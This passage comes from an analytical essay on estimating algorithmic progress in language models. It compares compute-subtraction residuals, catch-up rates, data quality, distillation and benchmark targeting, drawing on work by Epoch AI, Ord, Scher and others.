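The developer does the same thing each time and gets the same gain. An analyst who counts only pre-training compute records steady algorithmic progress, while one who counts all training compute sees rapid progress that fades and then turns into decline. Neither result describes what happened, because the developer improved no algorithm and only used more post-training compute, which was negligible at first and later became substantial. A residual of 0.4x means that the same compute would have produced more capability if the developer had used it for pre-training.

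If post-training has its own term, the analyst can use Ord's rate to split it between compute and better methods. In the example with 10 and 20 units, reinforcement-learning compute grew 20x, which accounts for a gain of about 2.7x at that rate. The total post-training gain was 5x, so better methods account for the remaining factor of about 1.8.

According to Epoch AI, tripling post-training compute was at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute. At Ord's rate, tripling post-training compute would be only as useful as multiplying pre-training compute by about 1.4.

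The step from o1 to o3 is a possible but rough test. Reinforcement-learning compute grew 10x, and the ECI rose from 142.7 to 147.1. At the Llama slope, that gain is equivalent to 2.4x to 3x more pre-training compute, close to Ord's 2.2x and far from the 10x or more implied by Epoch AI's statement. However, each score has a margin of error of a point or two, and OpenAI may have changed other things, including the underlying pre-trained model.

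The two views may describe different stages. Adding a little reasoning training to a model brought a gain of about 10x for very little compute, which fits Epoch AI's statement. Further reasoning training has brought much smaller gains per tenfold increase in compute. If this is right, the first gain came mostly from a new technique, and later gains depended more on compute.

In October 2025 Ord expected a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to produce one more jump, after which further increases would be too expensive. By his estimate, developers had already increased it about 1,000,000-fold while at most doubling the total cost of training. Growth in the index has not slowed since then, but this does not refute Ord's claim, which is about cost. The gains could have come from larger training runs, better pre-training or better methods of reinforcement learning.

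### The reasoning and non-reasoning trends

The ECI appears to offer a simple way to isolate the gains from post-training. Epoch AI fits one line to the ten non-reasoning models that set a record for their type, from GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025), and another to 13 record-setting reasoning models, from o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026). The non-reasoning line rises 6 points a year and the reasoning line rises 14.

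If each tenfold increase in compute adds 9 to 11 points, a yearly rise of 6 points corresponds to effective compute growing 3.4x to 4.5x. Dividing by the 5x annual growth in training compute leaves a residual of 0.7x to 0.9x. A residual below 1x would mean that pre-training recipes had become slightly worse each year. The unrounded trend of 6.4 points gives a residual of 0.7x to 1x.

This does not show that pre-training algorithms stopped improving, because the 5x describes the largest training runs and the models on the non-reasoning line were mostly much smaller. Between GPT-4 and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the record rose by 8.1 points in 19 months, equivalent to 5x to 8x more effective compute. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet used at most three times GPT-4's compute, as Epoch AI estimates for most leading models of the period, the recipe improved by at least 1.4x to 1.8x a year.

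Starting the trend at GPT-4 also lowers it. GPT-4 scores 126.2, about three points above the fitted line at its release, and no non-reasoning model beat it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus scored 126.5 in February 2024. Gemini 2.0 Flash reached 135.8 in February 2025, a gain of 9.3 points in just over 11 months. Starting from Claude 3 Opus is as selective as starting from GPT-4, since it leaves out the flat year before. But one early score can greatly change a line fitted to ten models, particularly one as uncertain as GPT-4's, which has a 90% interval of 121 to 130.

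The residual also depends on the slope. With the lower slope from Llama 3.1 alone, a tenfold increase in compute adds only about 6.6 points, so a gain of 6.4 points a year leaves a residual of 1.9x instead of one below 1x.

Developers can also use a better recipe to make a cheaper model instead of a more capable one. If a company matches last year's score with a third of the compute, its recipe has become three times as efficient, but the record score has not changed. Such gains appear in the leading models' scores only when a developer combines the better recipe with a large training run.

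For simplicity, Epoch AI counts every model released after GPT-4.5 as a reasoning model, which hides any later progress in pre-training. The Instruct version of Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, released in July 2025, answers directly instead of reasoning at length first. It scores 139.0, more than GPT-4.5's 137.6, although GPT-4.5 was one of the largest models of its time. This suggests that models without long reasoning were still improving, though Instruct's score also reflects its own post-training.

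Better pre-training also raises the reasoning line, because every reasoning model starts as a pre-trained model. The difference between the trends, about 8 points a year, is equivalent to 5x to 7x more effective compute. This difference isolates post-training's yearly contribution only if pre-training improved at the same rate in both periods. There is little evidence that it did, because the lines overlap for less than six months.

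The reasoning line also started 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line in September 2024, equivalent to about 3x more compute. A single yearly rate for post-training would combine this one-time jump with the faster growth that followed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found the same pattern in two other measures of capability. It warns that the reasoning label covers several changes that happened within the same few months: more reinforcement learning, long written-out reasoning, and more compute used to answer each question.

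### Inference compute

None of the three conventions subtracts inference compute. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is a clear example because users can switch its extended thinking on or off without changing the trained model or its training compute. Any improvement from thinking therefore goes into the residual, and the ECI records the better score.

Ho and Berg used this switch to divide the gain from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and found that reasoning training and extended thinking contributed roughly equally. If the total gain was about 10x, each contributed about 3x, since the two factors multiply. Extended thinking made the model write 10 to 20 times as many tokens.

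Ord attributes more of the improvement to longer reasoning. His earlier essay, *Evidence that recent AI gains are mostly from inference*, separates the gain from reasoning training when the model writes the same amount from the gain when it writes more. On MATH level 5, a set of competition problems, training alone added 6 percentage points. Reasoning chains up to 30 times as long added another 28, or 82% of the total gain. On GPQA Diamond, training contributed somewhat more, but most of the gain still came from longer reasoning.

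The methods partly explain the difference. Even with thinking switched off, Claude 3.7 Sonnet writes two to three times as many tokens as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Ho and Berg count the resulting gain as training. Ord holds the number of tokens fixed. Ord also measures gains in percentage points on a benchmark, while Ho and Berg measure them in equivalent compute, so they can divide the same improvement differently.

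The gain can reasonably be called algorithmic. The residual measures how much better a model becomes at a given amount of training compute, and reasoning training makes a model better without using much more compute. An older model cannot get the same result just by writing 30 times as much. Developers had to discover how to train models to use the extra tokens well, which is as much an algorithmic advance as a new architecture.

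The opposing argument is that the subtraction is meant to separate better methods from more compute, and a model that uses 30 times as much compute for each answer is using more compute, whether or not the developer used it during training. Companies also pay for that compute every time someone uses the model. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that much of the recent progress on benchmarks was possible only with more costly models. It also found that the price of reaching a fixed level of performance has been falling by 5x to 10x a year, partly because of better hardware and competition.

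It is also hard to tell how much of the improvement reflects skill, because a model can raise its score by brute force, for example by producing many answers and choosing the most common one. These gains also form a roughly straight line on a logarithmic chart. Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* points out that it is hard to distinguish o1's reasoning from brute force using OpenAI's published charts, though it guesses that o1 does better.

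As a rough comparison, Ord uses an exchange rate in which 1,000x more inference compute is equivalent to 100x more training compute. At that rate, writing 10 to 20 times as many tokens should be equivalent to about 5x to 7x more training compute. Extended thinking gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet a gain equivalent to only about 3x. That is no more than extra inference compute would normally produce, which supports treating the gain as compute. But the comparison assumes that a model can use the extra tokens, an ability it learned from reasoning training.

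Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that token counts alone can't identify inference scaling, because a longer task needs more compute, just as it takes a person more time. On this view, a gain comes from inference scaling only if the model's cost rises as a fraction of what a person would cost for the same task. Redwood Research suspects that in 2025 new models mostly did better at the same fraction of human cost.

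Some evidence suggests that longer reasoning mattered more when developers introduced reasoning models than in the step from o1 to o3. Ord found that o1 needs about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, and that o3 needs about three times as many as GPT-5 on two benchmarks. At his exchange rate, using a third as many tokens is equivalent to about 2x the training compute. The improvement from o1 to o3 on the index was equivalent to 2.4x to 3x the training compute, so most of it would probably remain if both models wrote the same amount.

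In the example with 10 and 20 units, suppose that 3x of the 20x growth in effective compute came from the new model writing longer answers. Removing that 3x would reduce the residual from 10x to 3.3x if the analyst counts only pre-training compute, and from 5.5x to 1.8x if they count all training compute. The effect of inference would be larger than the difference between the two conventions.

Analysts could make this correction if they knew how much compute each score required. Epoch AI records how many tokens models generate in its own benchmark runs. Converting tokens into operations also requires knowing how many parameters the model uses per token, which developers of closed models rarely publish. For these models, the nearest public substitute is the price per token, but that price includes both the developer's computing costs and its profit margin.

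## Data, distillation and the compute needed to match an older model

Analysts can estimate efficiency gains without a slope by picking a score that one model has reached and recording how much training compute later models needed to reach it. The yearly fall in that amount is called catch-up progress. The central estimates from these direct measurements are 10x or more a year, compared with the 6x that Ho and colleagues calculated with the slope. The difference comes partly from noisy data and partly from later models' ability to learn from earlier ones.

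### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

The residual in the calculations so far describes frontier progress, the yearly gain in how much capability the best recipes get from a given amount of compute. Measuring it directly would require scaling up last year's recipe until it matched this year's best model. Developers have little reason to pay for such a run, so the calculations use the slope $k$ instead. Measuring catch-up progress requires only the release dates, scores and compute estimates of existing models.

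The two rates are equal if better recipes raise the line relating capability to compute without changing its slope. Suppose an older model with recipe quality $b_0$ and a newer one with $b_1$ reach the same score:

$$k\ln F_0 + b_0 = k\ln F_1 + b_1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \ln\frac{F_0}{F_1} = \frac{b_1-b_0}{k}$$

The right-hand side is the residual, $\Delta b/k$. The saving is the same at every score, so it is the same for matching an old model as for improving on the best one.

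Catch-up progress and frontier progress stop being equal once a newer model can train on an older one's outputs. Suppose the strongest model so far used 10²⁵ FLOP and training recipes have since become three times as efficient. A developer could match it with about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If training on the strong model's outputs saves another factor of five, 6.7 × 10²³ FLOP is enough, and catch-up progress is 15x. A developer who wants to beat the strongest model has no better model to learn from, so frontier progress is still 3x. Epoch AI's newsletter also notes that learning from an existing model reduces the compute needed to match it but doesn't let anyone reach a higher level with the same compute.

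Catch-up can also be faster because other companies learn from one company's success that a result is possible, and sometimes how to get it. A regulator who worries about how soon small developers could train a dangerous model needs the catch-up rate. A forecaster who wants to know how much the best models would improve if training compute stopped growing needs the frontier rate.

### Direct measurements

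Ho and colleagues sorted models into capability bands 0.3 units wide. In each band they found the first model with a compute estimate, then each later model that had used less compute than any before it. If at least three models qualified, they fitted a line through them. Ten bands had enough data, and the yearly fall in compute ranged from 2x to 400x, with a median of about 10x. Estimates for neighbouring bands differed widely, from 400x a year for models between 1.2 and 1.5 units to 10x for those between 1.4 and 1.7. They consider the method "quite unreliable" and use it only as a check.

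The width of the bands is one source of error. At a slope of 0.168, a difference of 0.3 units corresponds to a sixfold difference in compute. If the first model in a band scores near the top and a later one near the bottom, the method can show a sixfold reduction in compute with no improvement in the recipe.

They also measured how much capability rose among models within a factor of about 1.4 of the same training compute. The median gain was 0.4 units a year, and gains ranged from 0.1 to 1.6. At the same slope, 0.4 units is equivalent to about an 11x difference in compute. This is close to the median of 10x, as expected if the line shifts in parallel, but with ranges this wide the match could be due to chance.

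Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the risks of advanced AI, made a larger attempt in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). He took compute figures from Epoch AI and scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which at the time averaged ten benchmarks. For every fifth point on the index, he tracked the least compute any model had used so far to reach at least that score, then fitted a line through the successive records.

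| Score to reach | Records | Period | Yearly fall in compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | March 2023 to August 2025 | 16x |
| 10 | 3 | March 2023 to April 2024 | 70x |
| 15 | 6 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 11x |
| 20 | 8 | March 2023 to July 2025 | 9x |
| 25 | 7 | July 2024 to July 2025 | 210x |
| 30 | 5 | December 2024 to September 2025 | 17x |
| 35 | 5 | January to September 2025 | 26x |
| 40 | 6 | January to September 2025 | 16x |
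| 45 | 6 | February to September 2025 | 30,000x |

Three higher scores had only two records each and gave rates of 2x to 11x a year. The median of all twelve rates is 16x a year. Scher also averaged the logarithms of the rates, giving more weight to the scores he trusted and none to the three highest, and got 57x, which he rounds to 60x. Without the score of 45, this average falls to about 25x.

Scher doesn't take either figure as his final view. His overall guess is 20x a year, with an 80% interval from 2x to 200x.

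As a check, he compared two models from Alibaba. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, took about 7.8 × 10²³ and did better on benchmarks. Training compute fell 11x, a rate of about 47x a year. The newer model used about 60 million output tokens on the index's tests, compared with 8.5 million for the older one, so it partly replaced training compute with inference compute. But the two models were close in performance before post-training, which suggests that much of the reduction came from pre-training.

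The table probably overstates the compute first needed to reach the low scores. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model in the data to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20, because weaker models from the same period had no compute estimate or no score. Months earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.3, but its compute is unknown. The record for a score of 5 therefore starts with the compute of a far better model, and part of the later fall in compute comes from correcting this starting point.

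Errors in compute estimates also push the rate up. An estimate that is too low can set a new record for least compute, while one that is too high usually has no effect. If ten models used the same compute and outsiders estimated each with random error, the record would still tend to fall as the models were released. Scher's early versions gave rates as high as 200x until he corrected mistakes in Epoch AI's figures for two small models.

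### The dispute over Scher's estimate

A critic who replied to the post argued that the method was unreliable because its results ranged from about 1x to 19,400x a year, depending on the score and on which compute estimates Scher trusted. With the least certain estimates included, Grok 4, released in July 2025, was the first model in the data to reach some scores. Far smaller training runs matched it within weeks, which implied rates from 10⁸x to more than 10¹⁶x a year.

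The critic also thought the high average came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. People in the field widely believe that Meta and xAI made up for inefficient recipes with large amounts of compute, so later developers could match these models with much less. On this view, catching up with Grok or Llama is different from catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini, and a single rate would not accurately describe either one.

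When Scher reran the analysis without the two models, the weighted average fell from 57x to 44x and the median stayed at 16x. The critic conceded that the claim about the two models was wrong, but still thought the drop in the average was large for removing two data points. Scher had also removed the record-setting models one at a time. The compute needed for a score of 45 fell by more than 3,000x a year whichever model he left out. But for a score of 10, which has only three records, removing one model could change the rate from 70x to 1.15x or to ten million.

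These tests show that no single developer explains the result. They don't make the high rates believable, because rates in the thousands come from comparing models released within a few months of each other. The median is less sensitive to such comparisons, and both sides preferred it or something close to it. The critic agreed that 3x a year is too low for catch-up and thought 16x to 26x was reasonable, if slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score.

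DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, scored 65.9 on the index with about 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher's post also forecast the least compute that would be needed to reach a score of 65 one year later, and the critic responded with a forecast of the same quantity.

| Forecaster | Central forecast | 80% interval | Implied fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 1.9 × 10²² to 1.9 × 10²⁴ | 20x |
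| Critic | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 6 × 10²² to 10²⁴ | 13x |

The date has passed, but nobody can settle the forecasts by looking up a score, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests. With version 4.0, the best score dropped from 73 to 50, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that in August 2026 the leading model had 63 points on a later version, so no model of any size had reached 65 on that scale. The current version, 5.0.1, combines nine evaluations.

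Someone could still resolve the forecasts by finding DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp's score on a newer version of the index and looking for the smallest training run that matches it. One candidate is Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which Willison reported at 52 points in August 2026, one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion parameters. A score of 65 on the old version probably corresponds to less than 50 on the newer one, so the Qwen model has probably passed it.

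Its training compute is harder to judge. If the model uses all 27 billion parameters for every token and Alibaba trained it on 18 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen2.5, the run took about 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is above both intervals and just below the compute of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp. Alibaba would have had to train on fewer than 2 trillion tokens to match the critic's central forecast. A smaller model may have reached the same level with less compute, so this estimate doesn't settle whether the forecasts are right.

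### Better data

Much of the residual may come from better training data rather than better algorithms. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that forecasters should divide progress into compute, algorithms and data. His main example is Qwen3, which he describes as almost identical to Llama 2 in architecture and training method but far more capable. He attributes most of the difference to the training data. Meta trained Llama 2 mostly on loosely filtered web pages, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on large amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), with many mathematics, coding and multiple-choice problems.

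This data resembles the tests. Millidge compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have prepared it for one exam since birth. He expects Llama 2 to know more than Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008, but no benchmark measures that. So the residual partly reflects developers choosing data that suits the skills an index measures. Users benefit because they want many of the same skills, but a recipe that is ten times as efficient on an index may not be ten times as efficient at everything.

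He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply labelled data, each had revenue of around $1 billion, and he thinks most of it came from large AI developers. If so, part of the residual depends on how many experts a company can pay to write questions and answers, as well as on its researchers' ideas.

Millidge admits that he offers no detailed evidence. To test the claim, he proposed training old and new recipes on old and new data with the same compute to see which change helps more. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a later study on the writer Dwarkesh Patel's website, did much the same. For each year from 2019 to 2025, the team chose a public collection of text and an openly published model recipe, starting with GPT-2 and ending with OLMo-2. The texts ranged from OpenWebText, which contains pages that Reddit users had linked to, to UltraFineWeb, a much larger collection with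 more sophisticated filtering. The team trained small models with different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10¹⁹ FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

Over six years, better data reduced the compute needed for a given score by 12x, or about 1.5x per year, and better model recipes reduced it by 3.7x, or about 1.2x per year.

The gains from data and models overlap. If they were independent, changing both would reduce compute by 44x (12x from data times 3.7x from models), but the team measured a combined gain of 1.57x a year, or about 15x over six years. How much of this 15x belongs to data depends partly on which change the analyst counts first. Crediting data with its full 12x leaves only about 1.25x for the models, while crediting the models with their full 3.7x leaves about 4x for data, making the two roughly equal.

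The result may not hold for leading models, which use around ten million times more compute than the largest runs in the experiment. The team suggests that careful filtering matters most for small models, which have little capacity to spare, and that many changes to model recipes were valuable because they made very large training runs possible. The result also depends on the choice of benchmark. Training on the Pile, which includes scientific papers, computer code and patents, gave worse results than training on OpenWebText, probably because the benchmarks test general knowledge in ordinary English. The experiment also left out synthetic data and text written by paid experts, the two sources Millidge emphasises most.

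Even so, it is the most direct evidence available on his claim, and it supports the claim for small pre-training runs. But 1.57x a year is far below 6x, so it doesn't explain the whole residual. Post-training and gains that appear only in larger runs could account for some of the remainder.

### Distillation

In distillation, a smaller model, the student, learns from a larger one, the teacher. In the strict sense of the term, the student learns to copy the probability that the teacher assigns to every possible next token. The term now also covers the simpler method of training the student on text the teacher generates, which is one kind of synthetic data.

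DistilBERT, an early example from 2019, kept 97% of the capabilities of Google's BERT with 40% fewer parameters and 3% of the training compute. If only DistilBERT's training is counted, efficiency improved by about 33x. Including BERT's training brings the total to 103% of BERT's compute, so distillation did not reduce the compute needed to reach that level for the first time.

Published compute figures normally cover only the student. If a developer makes several students from one teacher, an analyst could divide the teacher's compute among them. Suppose a teacher used 10²⁶ FLOP and each student uses 5 × 10²⁴. The saving relative to training the teacher is 20x if the analyst counts only the student's own compute, about 7x if ten students share the teacher's compute, and slightly less than 1x if there is only one student.

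Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their main estimate, but Scher kept them, arguing that developers who catch up will normally have existing models to learn from. Both choices are reasonable for the rate each was trying to measure. Some distilled models probably remain in Ho's estimate, though. Ho suspects, for example, that OpenAI's o3 learned partly from GPT-4.5.

The compute that distillation saves depends on which skills the student has to keep. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for students of DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek made these students by further training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

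| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Student, 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student, 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student, 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter student scores less than 5 points below its teacher on MATH but more than 20 points below it on AIME and GPQA. Distillation reduced the pre-training compute needed for a given score by several orders of magnitude on MATH, but only severalfold on GPQA. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, thinks a student could keep most of a teacher's broad capabilities with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less.

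His evidence for broad capabilities is thin. Olmo 3, an open model, beat other open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its recipe, so 6x is an upper limit on the savings from distillation. OpenAI's mini models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People comparing answers preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time, but the mini models are much worse on some benchmarks.

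The extra training in distillation takes little compute. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens of R1's output, and training a 32-billion-parameter model on them takes about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a five-thousandth of the compute Epoch AI estimates for R1. An outside developer can collect such data through ordinary use of a model. Anthropic has accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting it from Claude.

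If distillation saves a factor of 3 to 5 on broad capabilities, and frontier progress is 6x a year, a developer matching a year-old model would need 18x to 30x less compute. Scher's overall guess of 20x falls within this range. This is only a rough consistency check, because it assumes that the two savings are independent and that the first model to reach each score was not distilled. The calculation also suggests that catch-up would slow if companies stopped letting outsiders use their best models.

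### Training for the benchmarks

A developer can also raise scores by training specifically for the tests, without a matching gain in general ability. This raises the index, and subtracting compute growth leaves the increase in the estimate of algorithmic progress.

Ho and colleagues tested for this by dividing benchmarks into two groups. They counted a benchmark as "optimized-for" if at least one of eight major developers had published its own model's score on it. They used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards, so that the groups were similarly difficult, and compared nine benchmarks that developers had reported with ten that they hadn't. When they estimated capabilities separately from each group, the scores were on average 0.12 units higher on the reported benchmarks.

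They then divided the benchmarks at random many times to see how often a gap this large appeared by chance. The average p-value was 0.22, so the gap isn't statistically significant. With so few benchmarks, the test could easily miss a real effect. It could also miss targeted training that raises scores in both groups, since a model trained on thousands of competition problems will probably do better on mathematics benchmarks that its developer never mentions.

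At a slope of 0.168, a gap of 0.12 units is equivalent to about twice the effective compute. If the whole gap were inflation that had built up over two years, it would have raised the yearly residual by a factor of 1.4, and correcting for it would lower the estimate from 6x to about 4x. Inflation that was the same at the start and end of the period would not change the yearly rate.

Catch-up estimates are probably more exposed to this problem. Ho thinks distilled models are more likely to be tuned to particular benchmarks, and OpenAI's mini models often do worse on tasks that require a lot of factual knowledge. Scher adds that the Artificial Analysis index favours recent models because it includes tasks that involve using software tools, which hardly anyone trained models to do two years earlier. An older model may therefore score low because its developer had no reason to teach it to use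 tools, and a small new model that has learned to use them will appear to match the older one with very little compute.

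## Whether compute and algorithms can be separated

Any set of models with scores and compute figures will yield a residual. It measures better recipes only if compute and recipes contribute to a score separately, as the equation $C = k\ln F + b$ assumes by giving each its own term. Turning the residual into a yearly rate of algorithmic progress, and using that rate in a forecast, can take up to four assumptions:

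- A better recipe saves the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a large one.
- Compute and recipes grow for separate reasons, so a slowdown in one would not slow the other.
- All developers have equally good recipes at any given date.
- Gains from successive years multiply, so 6x a year for two years makes 36x.

The evidence counts against all four to some degree, but some of the failures matter much more for the index than others.

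### Savings that grow with scale

The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies that language-model training became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to identify the innovations responsible. They trained small Transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models, replacing one modern component at a time with an older alternative. They compared how much compute each version needed to predict text equally well.

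Most components saved little compute. A newer way of encoding word positions made training 1.44x as efficient, and the AdamW optimiser, which adjusts the model's parameters, made it 1.67x as efficient as an older method did. All the changes together, including the switch to Transformers from LSTMs, an earlier type of network, made training 7.9x as efficient. Including published estimates for better data, better tokenisers and mixture-of-experts designs raises the total to about 76x, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

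Gundlach and colleagues think scale explains most of the gap. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve to each:

$$L - 1.9 = a\,F^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and $\alpha$ sets how quickly extra compute lowers the loss. The Transformer's $\alpha$ is 0.093 and the LSTM's is 0.067, so the Transformer's lead widens as runs get larger. The LSTM needed 7.9x as much compute to match a Transformer trained with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29x as much to match one trained with about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. The two exponents imply that the gap grows about 2.4x with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

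An earlier version of the paper, described in Epoch AI's newsletter, put the gaps at 6.3x and 26x. It extrapolated to 10²³ FLOP and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000x, or 2.23x a year. The revised version extrapolates only to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the trend value for notable models in 2023, and finds a gain of 3,360x, or about 2.1x a year. That total is the product of 352x from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, 3.7x from Chinchilla scaling (a 2022 correction to how developers divide compute between a larger model and more data), and 2.6x from everything else. The first two gains depend on scale and make up 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

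The extrapolation is the weak part of the estimate. Epoch AI points out that the original experiments ran from 10¹³ to 10¹⁸ FLOP, and stopped below 10¹⁷ for the LSTMs, so the figure for 10²³ extrapolates by five orders of magnitude. The revised figure still extrapolates by more than four. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, the total ranged from 485x to 35,860x, though the two scale-dependent changes always accounted for most of it. Their LSTMs may also be at a disadvantage, because researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers and published very little on scaling LSTMs.

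If the efficiency gap between two training recipes grows with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on which recipe is the reference. Suppose developers train larger mixture-of-experts Transformers every year and discover nothing new. These models are always about 2x as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so measured progress is zero against that reference, but their efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by about 63% a year.

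The Transformer's growing lead over LSTMs is less of a problem for the index than it may appear. It is not part of the 6x a year, because the slope $k$ comes from Llama models, which are already Transformers, and the index covers only models released since 2023. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the post-2017 Transformer refinements they tested barely changed the exponent (0.089 before, 0.093 after), which supports the assumption of parallel lines for that kind of change.

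They did not test reinforcement learning, and their figures for better data come from other studies. Epoch AI's newsletter cites a study by Khatri and colleagues in which better reinforcement-learning algorithms did change the slope of the training curves. Ho and colleagues could not use the index to check for scale dependence, because too few of their starting models covered several orders of magnitude of compute.

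The slope may also flatten as models grow. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) relates training compute to scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test of knowledge. Among 122 models from major developers, a tenfold increase in compute added 1.10 to the log-odds of a correct answer in the smaller half and 0.47 in the larger half. If the index behaved the same way, the Llama slope would be too steep for today's leading models, and the subtraction would understate their residual. But many compute figures for large closed models are guesses, and random errors in those figures also flatten a fitted slope.

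### Compute spent on experiments

Developers find better recipes by running experiments, which also take compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build a model around this. They use the METR time horizon as their measure of capability and assume that it depends on effective compute, $A \times F$, where $A$ is algorithmic efficiency. Efficiency in turn depends on experiment compute $E$:

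$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ describes how much extra experiment compute speeds up discovery, and $\beta$ describes how much harder ideas become to find as efficiency rises. If experiment compute grows at a steady rate, efficiency eventually grows at $\lambda/\beta$ times that rate. Growth in the time horizon is then proportional to growth in compute, so halving the growth of all compute halves the growth of the horizon.

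In this model, the subtraction still gives the right residual for past years. But the residual would not persist if compute growth slowed, because growth in experiment compute produced it.

Whitfill and colleagues tested one implication, that the horizon rises at a constant rate with the logarithm of training compute, and at the same rate for different recipes. They used the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and estimated most horizons from benchmark scores. A single slope fitted all 30 data points well, explaining 91% of the variation within groups, or 95% after correcting for how each family balanced model size and data. The curve flattened slightly at the highest compute levels.

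They acknowledge that this cannot distinguish their model from others with a constant slope. It supports the form of the equation used for the subtraction but is not evidence that experiment compute drives discovery.

They repeated the subtraction with the time horizon in place of the index. They divided the time horizon's growth by the slope and subtracted growth in training compute, which left 1.265 e-folds a year, or about 3.5x. The 95% interval runs from about 1.9x to 37x, which includes the 6x from the index.

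The model leaves out researchers, so it assumes there is no acceleration from AI systems doing research. When human labour is added, halving compute growth cuts horizon growth by about 45%, only slightly less than the 50% without it. It is still unknown how easily labour can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues describe an attempt to measure this from changes in relative prices as inconclusive.

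A commenter on the LessWrong post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* also argues that algorithmic progress depends on compute, using a historical hypothetical. If chips had stopped improving in 2011, when a good graphics card had 3 gigabytes of memory, and algorithms accounted for half of progress independently of hardware, the field should still have reached every later result at half the speed, including a GPT-4 trained on 2011 cards. The commenter finds this absurd, because cheap computation let researchers do the trial and error behind the algorithms. Another participant replies that the GPU limits people usually propose would still allow many small experiments. On that view, a cap on the largest runs would slow algorithmic progress much less than a shortage of chips would.

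### Differences between developers

In their 2024 estimate, Ho and colleagues assumed that efficiency depended only on the date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, shows how this assumption can distort the estimate. Developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are, so algorithm quality is probably correlated with the amount of data and compute used.

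If the developers with the best algorithms also train on the most data, a regression attributes some of the gain from algorithms to data and understates algorithmic progress. The bias reverses if a developer with better algorithms can lead the market with a modest training run while a competitor makes up for weaker algorithms with scale. Small runs then perform surprisingly well, so the regression underestimates the effect of data and overstates algorithmic progress. In Whitfill's simulations, with true progress of 45% a year, a correlation of 0.5 between algorithm quality and data produced an estimate of 16.5%, and a correlation of −0.5 produced 93%.

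Controlled experiments that hold algorithms fixed give an exponent on data of about 0.37, whereas Ho and colleagues had estimated about 0.04. The rate of progress is a ratio with this exponent in the denominator, so Whitfill initially concludes that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate about ninefold. The ninefold error applies to the logarithmic growth rate, so correcting it would reduce progress of 3x a year (1.1 e-folds) to about 1.13x a year. Whitfill warns that the two exponents could differ for many other reasons, and Ho and colleagues attributed the difference to the larger scale of the models in their dataset.

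The benchmark paper's main estimate of 6x is less exposed to this bias, because its slope comes from comparisons within model families.

Mertens and colleagues estimated the effects of training compute, release period and developer together, using 809 models released between late 2022 and early 2025. They found that Microsoft used training compute about 60x as efficiently as small developers did, and DeepSeek 2.3x as efficiently. Some of Microsoft's lead probably comes from its Phi models, which were trained largely on synthetic data, so it may partly reflect other companies' compute. The estimates for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are too imprecise to rank. Among models from a single developer, after adjusting for release date, those at the 90th percentile were 41x as efficient as those at the 10th.

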